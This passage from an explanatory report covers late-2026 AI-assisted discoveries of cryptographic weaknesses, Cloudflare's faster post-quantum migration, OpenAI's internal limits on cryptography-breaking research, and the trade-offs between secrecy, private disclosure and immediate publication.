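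They promised no date, money or particular product, so it would be hard to show later that one of them had broken a promise. The statement still helped smaller suppliers, who could be fairly sure which algorithms the largest companies would support. Anthropic signed it two days after publishing its theoretical attack on structured lattices. It still recommends ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*.

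Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge* that the day's announcements left many observers wondering whether the danger had already arrived. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare added to that impression by suggesting on X that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards. That name is misleading because nobody has shown that the standards will withstand mathematical attacks found by AI.

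According to TechSpot, Prince also wrote that researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not publish their methods, so Prince may have meant that other people would eventually find them.

### Google's deadline and Cloudflare's

On 25 March 2026, more than six months before OpenAI's October release, Google set a 2029 deadline for its own migration (*Cloudflare Joins Google*, 2026). Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, noted that this was a year earlier than the widely held deadline of 2030. About a week after setting the deadline, Google announced a much better quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves. Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and many websites, shared Google's concern about quantum computers and adopted the 2029 date on 7 April, citing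 Google's work and Oratomic's design for a small quantum computer.

On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) then moved the deadline for its post-quantum upgrade from 2029 to 2027, because "AI-accelerated research" had made the work more urgent. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the new deadline and the end of March as the first date to watch, when Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue a new kind of website certificate.

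On 30 September, before the October warnings, Zorz (2026) reported in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare would start issuing these certificates early in the year. The March date was therefore less rushed than it seems. Cloudflare had also applied to four root programs, which decide whose certificates browsers and other software will trust. December's announcement added a promise to finish everything else by the end of the year.

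Ferreira (2026), in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, identified the new type as Merkle Tree Certificates. They reduce the problem of long signatures. A browser may have to check several signatures each time it connects, and even the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes. In the new method, the issuer arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top. Each site sends the few hashes that link its certificate to the top, and an up-to-date browser will already have received and checked the top itself. For a batch of a million certificates, the site sends 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. It must still make one post-quantum signature to prove that it holds the secret key.

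### How much web traffic has changed over

According to Cloudflare's figures, most people's browsers already use post-quantum key agreement when they connect to Cloudflare's network. The first two figures below come from InfoQ (2025), and the April figure comes from Cloudflare.

| Date | Share of human web traffic to Cloudflare with post-quantum key agreement |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 29% |
| December 2025 | About 50% |
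| April 2026 | Over 65% |
| September 2026 | About 70% |
| December 2026 | 73% |

Nearly all of this increase came before the October release, so fear of AI explains little of it. Growth has slowed since April, probably because most people with recent browsers now have the new method and the rest use old devices or software.

The 73% covers only key agreement, and GeekRadar points out that those connections still use the older kind of certificate.

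It also covers only the visitor's connection to Cloudflare. When Cloudflare needs something from the website's own server, it makes a second connection, and in September about 15% of those servers used the new method. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that subtracting 15 from 70 doesn't give the percentage of visits that lose their protection on the way, because the 70% is a share of requests and the 15% is a share of servers. Depending on how busy the upgraded servers are, anywhere from hardly any visits to most of them may be protected all the way.

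Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) came out within hours of Anthropic's lattice papers. It argues that the attacks need quantum computers that don't exist, and that they would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Cloudflare has a stake in this because it has moved much of its traffic to ML-KEM, but the independent cryptographers of CIRG reached the same conclusion. Cloudflare also assured readers that their internet connections were "still safe". The lattice papers could not establish that, because those connections still depended on older signatures. The NSA revealed the separate discoveries the next day.

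### OpenAI's instruction to its researchers

On 30 November, the day Anthropic published its lattice papers, The Information reported in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that Chen told staff in an internal message to "tread carefully" and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He thought it could do more damage than a recent pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the web. PHP's developers had issued emergency patches on 21 October, and some organisations took their sites offline as attempts to exploit the flaws surged.

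Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information said that OpenAI was not halting its cryptography work entirely, so the headlines that called the instruction a ban went too far. OpenAI told staff not to ask the models about cryptography or run their own open-ended research with them, and the remaining work would be "need to know". A Chinese report, 东方财富网's *AI破解加密潜力与安全风险受关注 OpenAI、Anthropic同日发声* (2026), adds that the restrictions cover OpenAI's internal models and that important findings will go to defenders first.

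*OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI has not released the message, so the public has only second-hand accounts of it, none of which gives its date.

Knowing when Chen wrote would help to explain his purpose. On 5 December OpenAI confirmed that it had found weaknesses "in recent months". If Chen wrote after OpenAI found them, he was limiting who could continue a search that had already succeeded. Palazzolo noted that Chen told researchers to avoid lattices, among other subjects, although OpenAI had published a lattice theorem in August.

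### The case for not looking

Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography, which would take much of the choice away from American companies. Laboratories in other countries still have to make that choice, and American ones will too if the NSA lets the work resume.

A laboratory that doesn't search for attacks on public-key encryption has none to leak. An attack on a widely used system might fit in a few pages, which an employee or a foreign spy would have to copy only once. Unlike the PHP flaws, the weakness could take ten years to fix everywhere. If nobody finds it in that time, most of the systems it threatens will no longer be in use, and only old recorded traffic will still be exposed.

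Others may still look for flaws. Teams at the security firms Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws separately, with the Calif team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also released models that anyone can download and run, according to Free Press Journal. Whoever finds a flaw with one of those models decides whether to report it, and a hostile government would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

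One laboratory's restraint achieves more the further ahead it is. As an invented example, suppose four other groups are searching for the same weakness, and each has a 10% chance of finding it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 34%. Adding a fifth laboratory with the same 10% chance raises this only to 41%. If the fifth is far ahead and has a 50% chance, the figure is 67%, so its restraint would roughly halve the risk for that year. Over five years, though, the other four alone would have an 88% chance of finding the weakness. This suggests that restraint by a leading laboratory mostly delays the discovery, which helps only if people use the time to migrate.

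It is also hard to define which problems are off limits. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was about logical formulas, but other researchers then used it to slightly speed up attacks on structured lattices. Anyone writing a rule against "problems that might break cryptography" would have had to foresee that use, and a rule broad enough to include it would also cover a lot of ordinary computer science.

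If researchers don't look for attacks, people also end up relying on untested systems, which was part of Green's argument for testing now. Without Anthropic's attack, NIST might have made HAWK a standard.

### Telling the people affected first

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately, waits a few months for a repair and then publishes. Anthropic roughly followed this pattern. It told HAWK's designers about its findings a month before everyone else, and it showed the lattice papers to cryptographers and the US government before publishing them.

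This works less well for encryption in wide use, because no single maker can repair an elliptic curve. Those affected include every bank, phone company and software supplier that uses the curve, and a secret shared with all of them would soon be public. Free Press Journal gives the example of a bank that has to test a fix with its payment processors before attackers can use the flaw. The bank can't test much without telling the processors what it is changing.

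A laboratory therefore has to choose a few people to tell, and in this case the US government was among them. That was reasonable, because the government could press thousands of organisations to upgrade without explaining why. But the NSA also breaks codes, so the disclosure may have given it a new way to read other countries' messages. Users in those countries were told to upgrade quickly but had no way to judge that advice.

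Google partly addressed the problem of trust in March. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reported that the company withheld its improved algorithm for breaking elliptic curves but released a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. Such a proof convinces people that you know something without revealing it. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped. If you were guessing, your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So 20 correct answers should convince him, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

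Google's proof gave attackers little help, because cryptographers already knew that a quantum computer could break elliptic curves. To publish a similar proof, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to say which system it could break, and both companies were keeping that secret too.

### Publishing at once

If a laboratory publishes immediately, a hospital in Brazil learns about the weakness at the same time as the Pentagon. Other cryptographers can check the result, and organisations know which systems to replace first. Immediate publication also prevents weeks of rumours like those about RSA. If a hostile government already has the method, secrecy mainly helps that government.

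If a flaw were published immediately, criminals would learn about it on the same day as banks. A bank that needs five years to migrate would gain little from knowing exactly what was wrong with its signatures if thieves knew too. Immediate publication makes sense when nobody uses the scheme or nobody can run the attack. Anthropic still delayed publishing its results on HAWK and lattices, which met these conditions.

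Private disclosure is probably the best of the three policies for a practical weakness in a widely used system, as long as those told include some independent cryptographers. A laboratory could also publish its failed attacks immediately. A report that a laboratory had spent $1 million using a model to attack ML-KEM and made no progress would help users and give attackers little useful information. CIRG has asked for such reports.

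A laboratory can't know whether a search will produce a harmless theorem or a working attack, so it has to decide before it starts who may see the results. OpenAI's "need to know" rule is sensible in that respect, even if the instruction as a whole discourages useful tests.

### What the companies seemed to believe

Chen's message is better evidence of OpenAI's opinion than the joint statement, because he was writing to his own staff and asking them to give up research that had brought the company a lot of attention. He evidently thought that OpenAI's models might find something dangerous. He may have thought this unlikely, since even a 1% chance of "melting the internet" would justify some caution.

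Cloudflare's actions suggest that the danger is years away. The company knew more than the public, since Prince said it had been in a briefing, and it cut two years from its schedule. But it still planned to rely on older certificates for months, which would be reckless if it expected criminals to start forging them before Christmas. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to convert their own systems by the middle of 2027 are consistent with this.

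On 30 November, according to 东方财富网, Anthropic also disclosed that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused work on its strongest model in September. Both delays were expensive. OpenAI said its pause was for safety work in general, and neither company is reported to have cited encryption as the reason.

Some of the companies stood to gain from the alarm. Cloudflare was about to start issuing post-quantum certificates. Customers who replace old equipment in a hurry may move to cloud services run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. The Information reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy the security firm Trail of Bits, which could boost its cybersecurity business. Trail of Bits employs Keegan Ryan, but the talks are a poor reason to doubt his advice on the lattice papers, which was about a rival's research and agreed with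 CIRG's. A rumour that a company's model can break codes also makes the model sound impressive to investors.

Commercial interest could also push them towards reassurance. All eight companies run services that still depend partly on RSA or elliptic curves, and they would lose business if customers stopped trusting those services. Their public statements are therefore hard to interpret either way. The dates they set for their own systems are a better guide, because they would lose customers if they missed a weakness there and they have to spend money to meet the dates.
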